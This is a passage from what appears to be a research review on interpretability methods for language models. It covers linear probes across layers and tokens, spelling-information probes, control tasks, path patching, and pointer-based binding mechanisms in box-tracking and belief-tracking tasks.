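*Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) also provides direct evidence from boxes, using prompts with 20 boxes, each paired with one object, and no operations. At layer 15 of 30, linear probes at a box's letter identified its object about 99% of the time in all six versions of the model. This shows that a middle layer at this kind of token can encode an object almost perfectly, but not that the model keeps a running record, since the object is in the same phrase as the letter and nothing moves.

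Another experiment by Tang and colleagues partly answers the objection. They trained probes at every layer to classify an object as in a box, removed from it or never there. At the box numbers, these probes were accurate for the object-box pair in the current phrase, mostly around layers 5 to 10. When the labels instead covered all the changes so far, accuracy over the mentioned pairs fell almost to chance in CodeLlama, so reading only the last layer doesn't fully explain the missing record. However, the probes with cumulative labels also got much worse at the pair in the current phrase, which the same vectors do encode. Labels that mostly can't be predicted from the vector seem to have interfered with the training. A probe trained only on the contents of the box that has just changed might do better, but nobody has yet reported one for the middle layers.

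It is plausible that the model gathers the contents only after the box number in the query, but the probe scores alone don't establish this. Oh and Demberg's interventions support it better. They intervened at each combination of layer and token, and found that the model retrieved the object from its first mention, not from an updated record. Information about the boxes, unlike the object's identity, affected the answer mainly through tokens after the swap instruction.

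### What a full sweep would add

A full sweep trains a probe for every combination of layer and token. For the boxes task, it could separate several possibilities that the present scores run together:

- If the peach is readable in the middle layers at "Put the watch into Box 1", the model does carry the box's contents forward, and the low scores come from reading the wrong layer.
- If nothing is readable before the query but the contents appear in the middle layers at the query number, the model gathers them as soon as it can, and the last layer merely hides this.
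- If the contents are readable only at "the", at any layer, the model waits until it has to name an object.

The layers also constrain how information could have moved. If the contents first become readable at layer 15 at the query number and at layer 20 at "the", the model could have assembled them at the number and copied them to "the". If they instead became readable at layer 20 at the number and layer 15 at "the", the model could not have produced what "the" already contains at layer 15 this way, because attention there can read only lower layers. A probe can miss information that is present, so small differences in layer are not very reliable, but large ones would be hard to attribute to such misses.

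A sweep can also reveal a partial record. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B four-sentence descriptions of eight characters and probed a middle layer at all 32 full stops. They plotted accuracy in a grid of full stops by characters. Probes identified the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's trait well. Accuracy was lower for characters further back, except for the first one. A single average over all the characters would have hidden this pattern. The same grid for the boxes task could show whether a full stop encodes the last one or two boxes to change, even if it doesn't encode all seven.

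Researchers who can't probe every layer at every token should probably cut layers before they cut tokens. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the next move of two models as they reasoned about how to cross a maze. In GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy barely changed between layers 11 and 20. The choice of tokens mattered more. Probes at well-chosen tokens beat probes at random ones by 12 to 16 points at every layer. This result covers only one kind of information in one environment, but it suggests that a few layers spread through the network may be enough for a first pass.

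### How to run the sweep

CodeLlama-13B has 40 layers, so six tokens (the five above plus "Box" in the query) make 240 combinations of token and layer. Training one linear probe per noun for each combination takes 24,000 probes. The model has to process each prompt only once to produce the vectors for all of them, and with 5,000 prompts the stored vectors take up about 12 gigabytes.

1. **Choose tokens by their role in the text and work out the ceiling for each.** Operation sequences vary in length, so "the number in the last operation phrase" is a better definition than "the 60th token". For each token, calculate the best score that a perfect record would allow. For a local probe at the full stop, this is the 14% precision worked out above.

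2. **Keep the question as similar as possible across tokens.** Before the query, ask about the box that has just changed. After it, ask about the queried box. At both, ask about one other box as a control. Score objects from the current phrase separately from objects that were already in the box.

3. **Split the data by scenario.** The generator that Tang and colleagues use can turn one scenario into 84 prompts, with twelve lengths and seven queries. If some of these are in the training set and others in the test set, a probe can profit from having seen nearly the same text. Bogdan and Lindsey kept all the tokens from a prompt on the same side of the split for this reason.

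4. **Train a separate probe for each combination, with the same settings and amount of data.** A probe trained at one token may fail at another that holds the same information in a different form. Dimofte and colleagues found that linear probes trained at the ends of sentences scored 58% there but 41% at random tokens, where probes trained on random tokens scored 51%. Testing each probe at the other tokens is still worthwhile afterwards, because success would mean that the model encodes the information in a similar way at both.

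5. **Choose the layer on one set of prompts and report the score on another.** The best of 40 noisy scores is usually too good. If each score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points and all the layers were really equal, the best would look about 4 points better than it was. Neighbouring layers tend to err together, so the real bias is smaller. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) handles this by choosing the probe's layer on two random seeds and scoring it on a third, then repeating the process so that each seed has its turn.

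6. **Add controls.** One is a probe trained on shuffled labels, which scored 12.0% in one comparison in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, against 83.1% for the real probe. For the boxes task, the sweep also needs a probe on the input embeddings and the baseline that says "yes" to every mentioned object.

7. **Report recall, precision and F1 over the same objects at every token.** Balanced accuracy, which Dimofte and colleagues use throughout, is a good addition. It averages the accuracy on true and false labels, so a probe that always says "absent" gets 50% however rare the true labels are. The whole grid should appear in the results, and not only the best layer for each token.

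8. **Repeat the sweep on each model.** *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) compared several tokens near the end of the prompt. The best one for Gemma-3-27B was the marker that closes the user's turn, while for Qwen-3.5-122B it was the last token before the answer.

For long texts, Dimofte and colleagues offer an easier way to choose which tokens to probe. They use a lens, a fixed mapping from an activation to the words it makes the model more likely to say. At each token, they take the logarithm of the total probability that the lens gives to a list of relevant words, such as "left" and "up". Probes predicted the next move best at tokens with high values, even after the researchers excluded direction words and their neighbours. The method needs no labels, and a lens fitted once for a model works for any list of words.

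This is less certain to find a record of the boxes, because the lens picks up what the model is disposed to output, and a model could store the contents of Box 4 for later without being likely to output them. Dimofte and colleagues also tried to probe the layout of the maze, which is more like the contents of seven boxes than a single move is. Their linear probes stayed near chance at every selection of tokens, so that test of the method was inconclusive. For prompts as short as those in the boxes task, the full sweep takes so little compute that there is little reason to risk missing a token.

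## Separating what was already stored from what the question added

A probe that finds the peach and the watch at the final "the" gets the same score whether the model combined them earlier or did so because of the question about Box 1. Probing earlier tokens helps, but they differ from "the" in several ways besides coming before the question. A cleaner test keeps the facts and removes the question. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) did this for spelling. The last letter of "cat" never changes, so a model could have it available whenever it reads the word, or extract it only when a question requires it.

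### The same probe in four places

Acharya and colleagues tested 16 models from seven families, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their eleven tasks included naming a word's first, last or most frequent letter, giving its length, and counting how often a letter occurs in it. Each task had about 800 examples, drawn from a list of 6,000 common English words. For tasks whose answer depends only on the word, they trained the same type of linear probe on activations from four places:

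1. the word's own tokens in the neutral sentence: The word "cat" appears in this sentence.
2. the last token of that sentence
3. the last token of: Consider the word "cat". The answer is
4. the last token of the real question: The last letter of the word "cat" is

In the neutral sentence, the activations at "cat" can depend only on that word and the words before it, so no question can have influenced them. The activations at the end of the sentence show how much of the information at "cat" reaches a later token when no question requires it. "The answer is" prompts the model to answer without specifying which property to give. Each prompt had two versions, one with no examples before it and one with three.

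The scores need a stricter baseline than always guessing the most common answer. In the three-example version, guessing the most common last letter is right 14.5% of the time. A simple classifier that sees only a word's length and its unordered set of letters is right 55.2% of the time, because some letters are much more likely than others to end a word. A probe could do equally well from activations that don't encode letter order. Acharya and colleagues therefore fitted several predictors of this kind and used the best as a word-only floor. They left out any predictor that gives away the answer, such as length when the task is to give the length. They report accuracy relative to this floor, so +0.314 means 31.4 percentage points above it.

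A probe could also memorise that "cat" ends in "t". To prevent this, Acharya and colleagues split the data into three folds by word, so the probe is never tested on a word it was trained on. In an early trial with only about 100 words, a random split let a probe on Qwen3-8B identify the most frequent letter every time. On held-out words it was right 35.8% of the time, while always guessing the most common answer would have scored 30.9%. The small word list had inflated the random-split score and lowered the held-out score, which rose to 84.5% with the full list, against a baseline of 25.6%.

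They probed twelve layers and, for each test fold, chose the layer that was most accurate on the other two folds. This precaution matters less here than the others, because reporting the best layer instead would have raised any task's average score by at most 0.019.

### Last letters and word lengths

The table gives averages over the 16 models with no examples in the prompt. The "The answer is" column is calculated here from the shares of the signal that Acharya and colleagues report.

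| Property | Word's own tokens | End of neutral sentence | "The answer is" | Real question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First letter | +0.508 | +0.436 | +0.459 | +0.537 |
| Last letter | +0.314 | +0.115 | +0.168 | +0.356 |
| Most frequent letter | +0.165 | +0.084 | +0.132 | +0.283 |
| Word length | +0.003 | +0.029 | +0.085 | +0.193 |

All 16 models encode the last letter at the word itself. About 73% of that signal is already in the token embedding, which does not depend on context. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) also found spelling in embeddings. In three models with large vocabularies, its probes identified a token's first character with over 80% accuracy but did steadily worse on later characters.

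The 73% may overstate how much the embeddings encode about spelling. No word appears in both the training and held-out data, but a held-out word can end in the same token as a training word. The probe may then have learned that this token goes with "g" without learning anything about spelling that applies to new tokens.

For word length, by contrast, the probe hardly beats the floor at the word's own tokens. It reaches +0.193 at the end of the real question, and +0.383 with three examples in the prompt, while the score at the word is still only +0.019. Acharya and colleagues conclude that the model assembles the length at the answer position. That is the most natural reading, but the word's tokens might also encode the length in a form a linear probe can't detect.

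### The effect of model size

If the model only copied the stored letter to the answer position, a probe there should not do systematically better than one at the word. In Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, the answer-position probe does worse, scoring +0.257 against +0.307 at the word. In phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, it does better, scoring +0.434 against +0.344. Across all 16 models, the score at the answer position rises by 0.091 relative to the score at the word for every tenfold increase in parameters.

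The effect of asking the question also grows with model size. For the last letter, the gap between the real question and the end of the neutral sentence widens by 0.126 per tenfold increase in size, and three other letter tasks show similar growth. This growth comes entirely from the later layers. The slope for the last letter is 0.162 in the second half of the network and indistinguishable from zero in the first quarter. Models of every size show an early peak about a tenth of the way through the layers, perhaps because attention copies the spelling from the word just before. The neutral sentence ends further from the word than the question does, which could lower its score, but that distance is the same in every model, so it can't explain the trend with size.

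Acharya and colleagues find no reliable increase with model size in what the word's own tokens encode. The correlation with size is about zero for the most frequent letter and 0.47 (p = 0.066) for the last letter. With only 16 related models, these results don't rule out some real growth for the last letter.

The evidence for the trend with size also comes from only one wording of the question per task. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) studies whether models recognise that they are being tested, and finds that changing only the prompts that represented ordinary use moved the correlation between probe score and model size from +0.94 to −0.82. Noël takes a direction from one set of prompts and scores it on another, whereas Acharya and colleagues train and test on the same wording, so their result is less exposed to this problem. It would still be worth repeating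 their experiment with other wordings.

### Claims that did not survive the controls

Several findings disappeared under stricter checks. With three examples in the prompt, the end of the neutral sentence seemed to retain half of the last-letter signal. The probe there was right 54.8% of the time, against 94.5% after the real question, and

(0.548 − 0.145) / (0.945 − 0.145) ≈ 0.50

when the baseline is the most common letter. But 54.8% is slightly below the word-only floor of 55.2%, so none of that "retained" signal needs to be about the last letter as such.

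The first version of the counting task also had to be revised, because only 2 of 16 models beat the floor. Acharya and colleagues had balanced the correct answers, which made long words common among the high counts, since a letter rarely occurs three times in a short word. Matching the words by length was not enough, because the letter in the question and the number of repeated letters still predicted the answer (about half of the questions with the answer "three" asked about "e"). After they removed these shortcuts too, 14 models beat the floor. About half of the counting signal then remained without any question, so counting was not a clear case of assembly on demand, as word length was.

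The probe beat the model's own last-letter answers by 42 points in the three smallest models but by only 1 point in the three largest, so larger models appeared better at expressing what they encode. However, the probes in the largest models were already right 99% to 100% of the time, and the trend was no longer significant on a logit scale, which stretches differences near 100%.

A further control asked the wrong question, such as the word's length when the probe was predicting its last letter. Of the total rise from the neutral sentence to the real question, 22% appeared with "The answer is", another 8% with a wrong question, and the remaining 70% only with the right one. For the most frequent letter, the wrong question contributed 38% and the right one 40%, so much of that effect comes from being asked any question about characters.

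Acharya and colleagues conclude that putting the question before a word has no measurable effect on the word's encoding beyond that of an arbitrary change of prefix. In the main runs, the last letter was easier to read at the word's tokens in the real question than in the neutral sentence, by 0.062 on average and in all 16 models. To test whether the question caused this gain, the question-first control added a prompt in which the question follows the word: `In the word "cat", the last letter is`. Changing the opening from "The word" to "In the word" raised the score by 0.041. Putting the question first added only 0.021 more, with a gain in 11 of 16 models (p = 0.21).

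Word length fits this conclusion less well. Putting the question first raised the length score at the word's last token by 0.089, compared with 0.063 for the arbitrary change, and the score rose in all 16 models. This comparison was not one of the main tests, and the longer opening may explain the difference. But length is the only property with almost nothing stored at the word, so early work on the answer would be easiest to notice there. An equally long prefix that asks about a different property would be a better control.

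### Control tasks and selectivity

Acharya and colleagues did not use the best-known safeguard against probes that memorise, which is to train them on random labels as well. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, created a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and keeping it for all the word's occurrences, so "cat" might always count as a preposition. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

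On activations from ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the neural network's high score on random ones shows that it could have memorised many of its answers.

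Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between two sets of activations. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), probably because the word's identity is easier to decode there. The same could happen between token positions, since the activations at a word's own token encode its identity more directly than those at the answer position. Splitting the data by word already prevents a probe from scoring well by memorizing words, because it can't predict the random label of a word that wasn't in its training data. For the spelling study, a more useful control would assign a random letter to each word-ending token, to measure how much the probe gains from tokens that occur in both training and test words.

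*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks for not resembling language, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its new probe scored lowest on selectivity, although its other experiments suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded given the activations, which also accounts for the effort of learning them. Selectivity is probably safest for comparing tokens when the type of probe stays the same and only the reading position changes.

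### What the late signal could be

Acharya and colleagues leave open three explanations for why probes on larger models do better at the answer position than on the word's own tokens. The question may trigger a new computation, such as counting letters. The model may combine information from several tokens of the word. Or the information may have been there all along, in a form that becomes linear only in the later layers.

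Combining tokens is least likely to explain the result for the last letter, because a word's last token already contains that letter. It is a much more plausible explanation for length and the most frequent letter. Scoring single-token words separately would test this explanation, because any excess on those words must have another cause. Training a small neural network at the word's tokens would test whether the information changes format. If the network could read the length of held-out words while a linear probe could not, the later layers might only be making existing information easier to read.

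One possible new format is the model's ranking of the answers. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on pairs of wrong answers, labelled only by which of the two the model assigned a higher probability. The probes still picked out correct answers to new questions. Yu and colleagues argue that probes for concepts such as correctness often track these probabilities rather than the concepts themselves. Likewise, a probe for the last letter at the answer position may be detecting the letter that the model is about to output. Prompts that the model answers wrongly can help show whether the probe tracks the correct letter or the output.

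*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) separates the text from the question without relying on probes alone. Laubrock asked models whether a German text was written by a human or an AI, and swapped activations between versions of the same model from before and after a stage of its training. From the middle layers on, swapping activations after the text transferred the change in answers, but swapping those at the text did not. This locates an effect of training on the question's side of the prompt, but doesn't show whether that effect is new computation or a new format.

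### A neutral-prompt control for the boxes task

In the spelling study, the word is an obvious place to look for stored information, but the contents of a box have no such place because the peach, the watch and the apple appear in different phrases. Local labels also don't work before the query, so it is simplest to have every probe predict what is in Box 1, however the prompt ends. A probe at the last full stop could then score perfectly if that position held a complete record.

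The same story gets five endings:

| Ending | Names Box 1 | Asks for contents |
|---|---|---|
| none (read at the last full stop) | no | no |
| Box 1 faces the | yes | no |
| The answer is the | no | not explicitly |
| Box 4 contains the | no | yes, of another box |
| Box 1 contains the | yes | yes |

The experiment could run as follows.

1. Generate about 5,000 stories from 20 nouns instead of 100. A given noun is then in Box 1 in roughly 350 stories instead of 70, which gives each probe enough positive examples.

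2. Attach all five endings to every story, so that the ending can't predict the contents. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, report a probe that separated three kinds of reasoning perfectly and fell to chance once they removed differences such as the number of answer options.

3. Write several versions of each neutral ending, with the same number of tokens and the same last word. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) faced this problem when it compared bare statements with statements that the model had to judge, because one prompt ended in a full stop and the other in a colon.

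4. Set a floor with rules that don't track changes. One such rule places an object in every box that shares a phrase with it. In the worked example, it finds all eight correct pairs and adds two wrong ones (the apple in Box 0 and the jar in Box 2), for an F1 of 16/18, or 0.89. That is far above the 0.60 of the probes at "the", though the rule would do worse on longer stories. To remove the shortcut, select stories so that half of the objects ever linked to Box 1 have left it by the end, and score only those objects. The rule is then right half the time. Recent arrivals have had less chance to leave, so the order of mention needs balancing too.

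5. Train the probes and choose their layers as in the full sweep, with one set of probes per ending instead of per token. Splitting by noun is unnecessary because the contents are random.

6. Add a control for position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position in a chain of reasoning, because some positions had higher success rates than others. For the boxes, this means shuffling the contents of Box 1 among stories with the same number of operations.

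7. Run a question-first version. Put "What does Box 1 contain?" before some stories and "What does Box 4 contain?" before others, and read the last full stop. The two prefixes differ by one digit, so a longer opening can't explain a difference in how readable Box 1 is.

If the probes beat the floor only after "Box 1 contains the", the model brings the contents together in response to that question. If they do equally well after "Box 1 faces the", naming the box is enough, without asking for its contents. If they already succeed at the full stop, the model had the contents before any ending. In that case, scoring stories separately by how recently Box 1 changed would be useful, because Bogdan and Lindsey's probes also did well on the latest character and much worse on most earlier ones.

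Even if a probe succeeds at the full stop, the model may not have prepared the contents for a later question. Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps to predict words up to five places ahead from the activations of Gemma 2. The maps relied more on features useful for the next token than on features that training had shaped for later ones. Information about later tokens can therefore be a by-product of predicting the next one.

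Failure at every neutral ending would be harder to interpret, because the contents could still be spread over the operation phrases. The question-first version would then be the most informative part of the experiment. If a probe can read the contents of Box 1 at the full stop only when the prompt has named that box in advance, the model can keep a record of one box as it reads, and a general inability to update a record does not explain why it is missing in ordinary prompts. Tang and colleagues already have a prompt that would extend this test to all seven boxes, since it asks for the contents of every box before the story begins. Llama-3.1-70B answers about as accurately with that prompt as with the single-box version, but Tang and colleagues did not train probes on the seven-box prompt.

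## Finding what a token holds instead of the answer, and whether the model uses it

A probe for a box's contents can fail at a token that the model needs to answer. The token may hold a pointer, which directs later attention heads to the object, or a tag, which marks what has happened to it. A probe trained on the names of objects can miss both, so the low content-probe scores at the box numbers don't show that the model doesn't use those tokens. A probe can also find information at a token even if the model never uses that copy. Interventions help with both problems, and for the boxes task they have revealed much of the information that passes between tokens.

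### How one head can steer another

An attention head computes a query vector from the residual stream at the receiving token and a key vector from the residual stream at each source token. The larger the product of query and key, the more weight the source gets. The head then copies a third vector, the value, from the source.

An earlier head can therefore affect a later one in three ways. It can write something at the source token that the later head copies as part of the value (V-composition). It can write something there that changes the key, and so how much weight the source gets (K-composition). Or it can write something at the receiving token that changes the later head's query, and so where that head copies from (Q-composition). Information that works through the query or the key, as an order ID such as "second in the list of descriptions" can, can determine the answer without being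 part of it.

### Path patching

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced these connections in Llama-7B. Their prompts described seven boxes with one object each and included no operations, so no objects moved. The boxes had random letters instead of numbers, and each object came before its box's letter, as in "The apple is in Box F". Each prompt ended with a query phrase such as "Box F contains the".

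Their main tool was path patching, which measures how much a sending head matters to one particular receiver. For each pair, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and record the probability of the correct object, p₀.
2. Run it on a noise prompt with different objects, letters and query, and store the output of every head.
3. Run the original prompt again, but give the receiver the sender's output from the noise run. The other heads keep their original outputs.
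4. Record the new probability p₁ and compute the score (p₁ − p₀) / p₀.

For example, if the probability falls from 0.60 to 0.15, the score is −0.75, and the receiver depends heavily on that sender. A score near zero means the connection hardly matters for this answer.

The search runs backwards from the output. In the first round the receiver is the model's final prediction, and the heads with the most negative scores form Group A. Those heads become the receivers in the next round, which identifies Group B, and repeating the step identifies Groups C and D. The scores rank the heads but don't determine how many belong in the circuit, so the researchers started with 90 and dropped those that contributed less than 1% to its performance, which left 72.

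To test the circuit, Prakash and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output. With only the circuit's 72 heads intact, the model named the right object in 66% of prompts, the same as the complete model. Random sets of 72 heads scored almost zero, and guessing among the seven objects would score 14%. Removing Group A reduced the circuit's accuracy to zero, but the complete model still scored 19% without it, so heads outside the circuit can perform part of Group A's function.

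### From the earlier box number to the object

In the running example, and without any operations, the circuit would answer "Box 1 contains the" in this order:

| Group | Token where the heads write | Token they mainly attend to | What they contribute | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | "1" in the description | the rest of "the peach is in Box 1" | information about the phrase | 5 |
| C | "1" in the query | "1" in the description | the object's position in the list | 20 |
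| B | "the" | "1" in the query | the same position, now at the last token | 7 |
| A | "the" | "peach" | the object itself | 40 |

Group A heads copy information about the peach directly from its own token to the end of the prompt. That information doesn't have to pass through either box number token, so a content probe could fail at both tokens even in a model that answers correctly. But without the position information from these tokens, Group A would not attend to the right object.

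A separate experiment with attention knockout, which blocks attention from one token to another, supports this route. Prakash and colleagues found that the last token of the prompt needed access to the queried box's letter in the early layers and to the correct object in the later ones. Blocking its access to a random earlier token did not hurt performance.

To find out what each group of heads transmits, they copied a head's output from a partner prompt into an original prompt. In one pair, the original put a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and asked about Box X. Its partner put a book in Box A, a cup in Box B and a computer in Box C, and asked about Box C. After the copy, the model should answer "computer" if the head carries the object, or "cross", the third object in the original list, if it carries the position.

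Similar pairs tested for the object and for the box's letter. All 40 heads in Group A carried the object, while 14 of the 20 in Group C and 5 of the 7 in Group B carried its position. The test did not establish a role for Group D, which the table describes based on what its heads attend to. Removing Group D also did the least damage, leaving the complete model at 58%.

The researchers suspect that the model numbers the object-box pairs, since position doesn't seem to be a simple count of tokens. Transferring position succeeded in 35% of cases when one prompt started with random text and in 38% when it had extra words between the object and the box, but in only 25% when it started with an additional box description. All these rates are low, which suggests that the model also uses something besides position.

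Tang and colleagues traced the same kind of circuit for an object added by PUT. In CodeLlama-13B, the circuits for the initial description and for PUT share many heads in Groups A and B but few in C and D. Yet replacing one circuit's Group D heads with the other's preserved the result better than swapping any other group, so different heads appear to perform the same function of attaching an object to a box. Both circuits also carry positions along largely the same directions in the residual stream. The last token of "Box 1 contains the" can therefore receive one pointer to the peach and another to the watch.

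In that model, the position signals were strongest in layers 15 to 25, and the signals for the objects themselves were strongest in layers 30 to 40. This fits the finding that content probes at "the" do best near the final layers. Layer 20 may be too early for a probe at that token to find the object, even though the information that selects the object is already there.

### A pointer first, the answer a few layers later

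In a later paper, *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) distinguish a pointer from an answer much more sharply. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct stories in which two people each fill a container. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains, and the prompt ends with "Answer:".

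They describe the model's method as a lookback. An earlier token holds an address and a payload that may be useful later. A pointer at a later token matches the address, and attention then copies the payload to the later token. The pointer and the address derive from the same source, so they match even though the model stores the payload before the question appears.

The model does two lookbacks in a row in these stories. The word "coffee" carries the order IDs of Carla and the cup as its address, and its own order ID ("second drink") as the payload. When the question names Carla and the cup, the first lookback brings that payload to the final colon. The second lookback uses it as a pointer to fetch the word "coffee".

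To separate the two stages, Prakash and colleagues wrote a second story in which Carla first fills the cup with tea, and Bob then fills the bottle with water. They copied the vector at the colon from the run on this story into the run on the original. The model should output "tea" if the vector contains the answer, or "beer" if it contains only a pointer to the first drink, even though "beer" is not the correct answer to either prompt.

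Both happened, at different depths. Copying the vector from any layer between 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer", and copying it from a layer after 56 made it answer "tea" in all 80 cases. Other experiments located the earlier stages, including one in an earlier version of the paper that found the source of the order IDs. The whole sequence in this 80-layer model is roughly:

- In layers 20 to 34, the tokens for the characters and containers carry their own order IDs.
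- In layers 33 to 38, the drink tokens carry those IDs as addresses, along with an order ID for the drink.
- In layers 34 to 52, the colon carries the drink's order ID.
- After layer 56, the colon carries the drink.

At layer 45, the vector at the colon already determines which drink the model will name, but it transfers the drink's position in the list to another story, not its name. A probe trained on the names of drinks could easily fail there, but that failure would not show that the model had yet to process the question. A probe for "first or second drink" would be the better test.

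### Three kinds of pointer

With only two drinks, position in the list is enough to identify the answer. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested lists of up to 20 groups of related items in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Position worked well at the start and end of a long list but was imprecise in the middle, where it explained only about 20% of the answers in Gemma-2-2B. Linear probes for position also separated the first and last groups easily, while the middle groups overlapped, more so in longer lists.

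The models make up for this with two other mechanisms. One of the paper's examples shows how they differ. The original prompt contains the facts that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. In the second prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. Copying the last token's vector from the second prompt into the original can lead to several answers:

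| Mechanism | What the copied vector contains | Answer in the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| positional | "second pair" | jam |
| lexical | "the item that goes with Ann" | ale |
| reflexive | a direct pointer to "pie" | pie |
| none of these | nothing that affects retrieval | tea |

The reflexive mechanism is hard to distinguish from the answer itself, since both lead to "pie". Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the second prompt so that Ann loves cod, which does not occur in the original. A vector containing the answer should make the model output "cod", but a pointer to "cod" should fail because the word is not in the original prompt. At the last layer before retrieval, the model did not output "cod". One layer later it did, which rules out that the model simply avoids words missing from the prompt.

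A combination of the three mechanisms predicted the model's answers far better than position alone. The combination averaged 0.95 in Gemma-2-2B on a measure of similarity between predicted and actual probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. Position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every item the same probability.

In the boxes task, word order determines which mechanism can work. In "the peach is in Box 1", the vector at "peach" cannot contain the box number, because the number comes later. A lexical search for "the object that goes with Box 1" therefore has nothing to match at the object's token. A pointer could instead start at "peach", pass to the "1" that follows, and reach the end of the prompt through the "1" in the query.

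Attention knockout in Gemma-2-2B fits this explanation. When the answer was the object, blocking attention from the box name in the query to its earlier mention and the token just after it reduced accuracy to 6%. When the answer was the box, blocking attention from the object in the query to all the earlier objects and boxes still left accuracy at 90%. The earlier box number is therefore essential when the answer is the object, as it is in the boxes task.

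Reflexive pointers also make a successful content probe harder to interpret. A pointer to "peach" presumably differs from a pointer to "watch", so a probe might recover the object's name from the pointer alone. The model would then still have to retrieve the object before it could answer.

### Probing for the order ID

A probe can also be trained to predict a pointer. Enouen and Galhotra trained linear probes at each box's letter to predict the box's place in a list of 20 (its order ID), where guessing would be right 5% of the time. Their probes for the object in the box, which were right about 99% of the time on the same vectors, served as a control. With this control, a drop in the order-ID score alone points to a problem with position rather than a poor representation overall.

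They compared small models that differ in how they encode position. The standard method, rotary position encoding, makes attention sensitive to the distance between tokens. In some models, every other layer can attend only to a window of 128 tokens, and in one version only these windowed layers have position encoding. The last two columns below give the results of patching in the style of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, as percentages of the model's answers.

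| Position encoding | Order-ID probe (%) | Object probe (%) | Answers that followed position | Answers that followed the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all layers, no windows | 94.8 | 99.0 | 17.6 | 56.6 |
| all layers, half with windows | 91.6 | 98.8 | 19.4 | 46.6 |
| windowed layers only | 82.7 | 99.4 | 10.0 | 68.6 |

The version with the least readable order IDs also relied on them least, and the object control shows that the loss was specific to position. The match isn't perfect, since the middle version had a slightly lower probe score than the top one but relied on position slightly more. The probe may also detect something simpler than an order ID, such as a token's distance from the start of the prompt. Because the descriptions follow a template, that distance nearly determines the token's place in the list. Inserting filler of random length between the descriptions would separate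 distance from list position.

The gap between the columns matters more. In the standard model, a probe recovers the order ID 95% of the time, yet fewer than a fifth of the answers follow it. High probe accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how much a model relies on the information. Reliance also varies widely between larger models. Among answers that Enouen and Galhotra could assign to one of the three mechanisms, position accounted for 65% in Qwen2.5-72B and 22% in Gemma-4-2B. Each of the 13 models that use ordinary rotary encoding in every layer relied on position more than any of the nine that vary the encoding between layers.

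### Changing the pointer after a swap

Static lists leave open what happens to the pointers when objects move. Oh and Demberg studied this with a swap between boxes. Suppose that Box R and the rabbit share the ID 0, Box S and the sock share 1, and Box T and the toy share 2. To swap R and S, the model could rewrite these pairs. It could also leave them alone and change only the lookup, by applying the rule

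ρ(0) = 1, ρ(1) = 0, ρ(2) = 2

When asked about Box R, the model then starts from 0, applies the rule to get 1, and retrieves the sock from where the text first mentioned it. The earlier evidence that the full stop after the swap does not hold a complete record favours this second account, which Oh and Demberg call retrieval-conditioned rebinding.

Path patching identified a small circuit for it. In Gemma2-9B, 38 of 672 heads were enough to answer correctly 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of the same size. The groups of heads resemble those in Llama-7B, plus heads that pass on information about the swap.

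Oh and Demberg next tested whether the heads in Group B carry a pointer or the object. They copied only the heads' attention weights from another prompt, which changes where the heads read from but not what is there. When the other prompt required reading from the first position, the logit for "rabbit" (the model's raw score for that word) rose by 6.79. In a control, the other prompt had an egg in place of the sock but required reading from the same position, and the logit for "egg" rose by only 0.26. The copied weights therefore carried the position to read from, not the new object.

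They then changed the IDs directly. For each head, they averaged the queries over many prompts that required ID 0, did the same for ID 1, and added the difference between the averages to the query in a new prompt. In Gemma2-9B, this moved attention to the other pair and raised the logit of that pair's object by 4.25 relative to the correct one. A shift in a random direction raised it by only 0.48. Shifting the keys in the same way also worked. When they shifted both together, so that query and key matched again, attention returned almost to normal.

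This result only partly carried over to other models. In Llama3.1-8B, shifting the query did no better than a random shift, while shifting the keys raised the other object's relative logit by 2.92. The pattern in Gemma3-12B resembled the one in Gemma2-9B but was much weaker.

One control in Gemma2-9B shows that attention to a token doesn't prove the model uses what the token holds. Shifting only the keys at the box tokens moved attention strongly but changed the relative logit by just 0.04, whereas shifting only the keys at the object tokens changed it by 4.35.

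### A removal tag in two places

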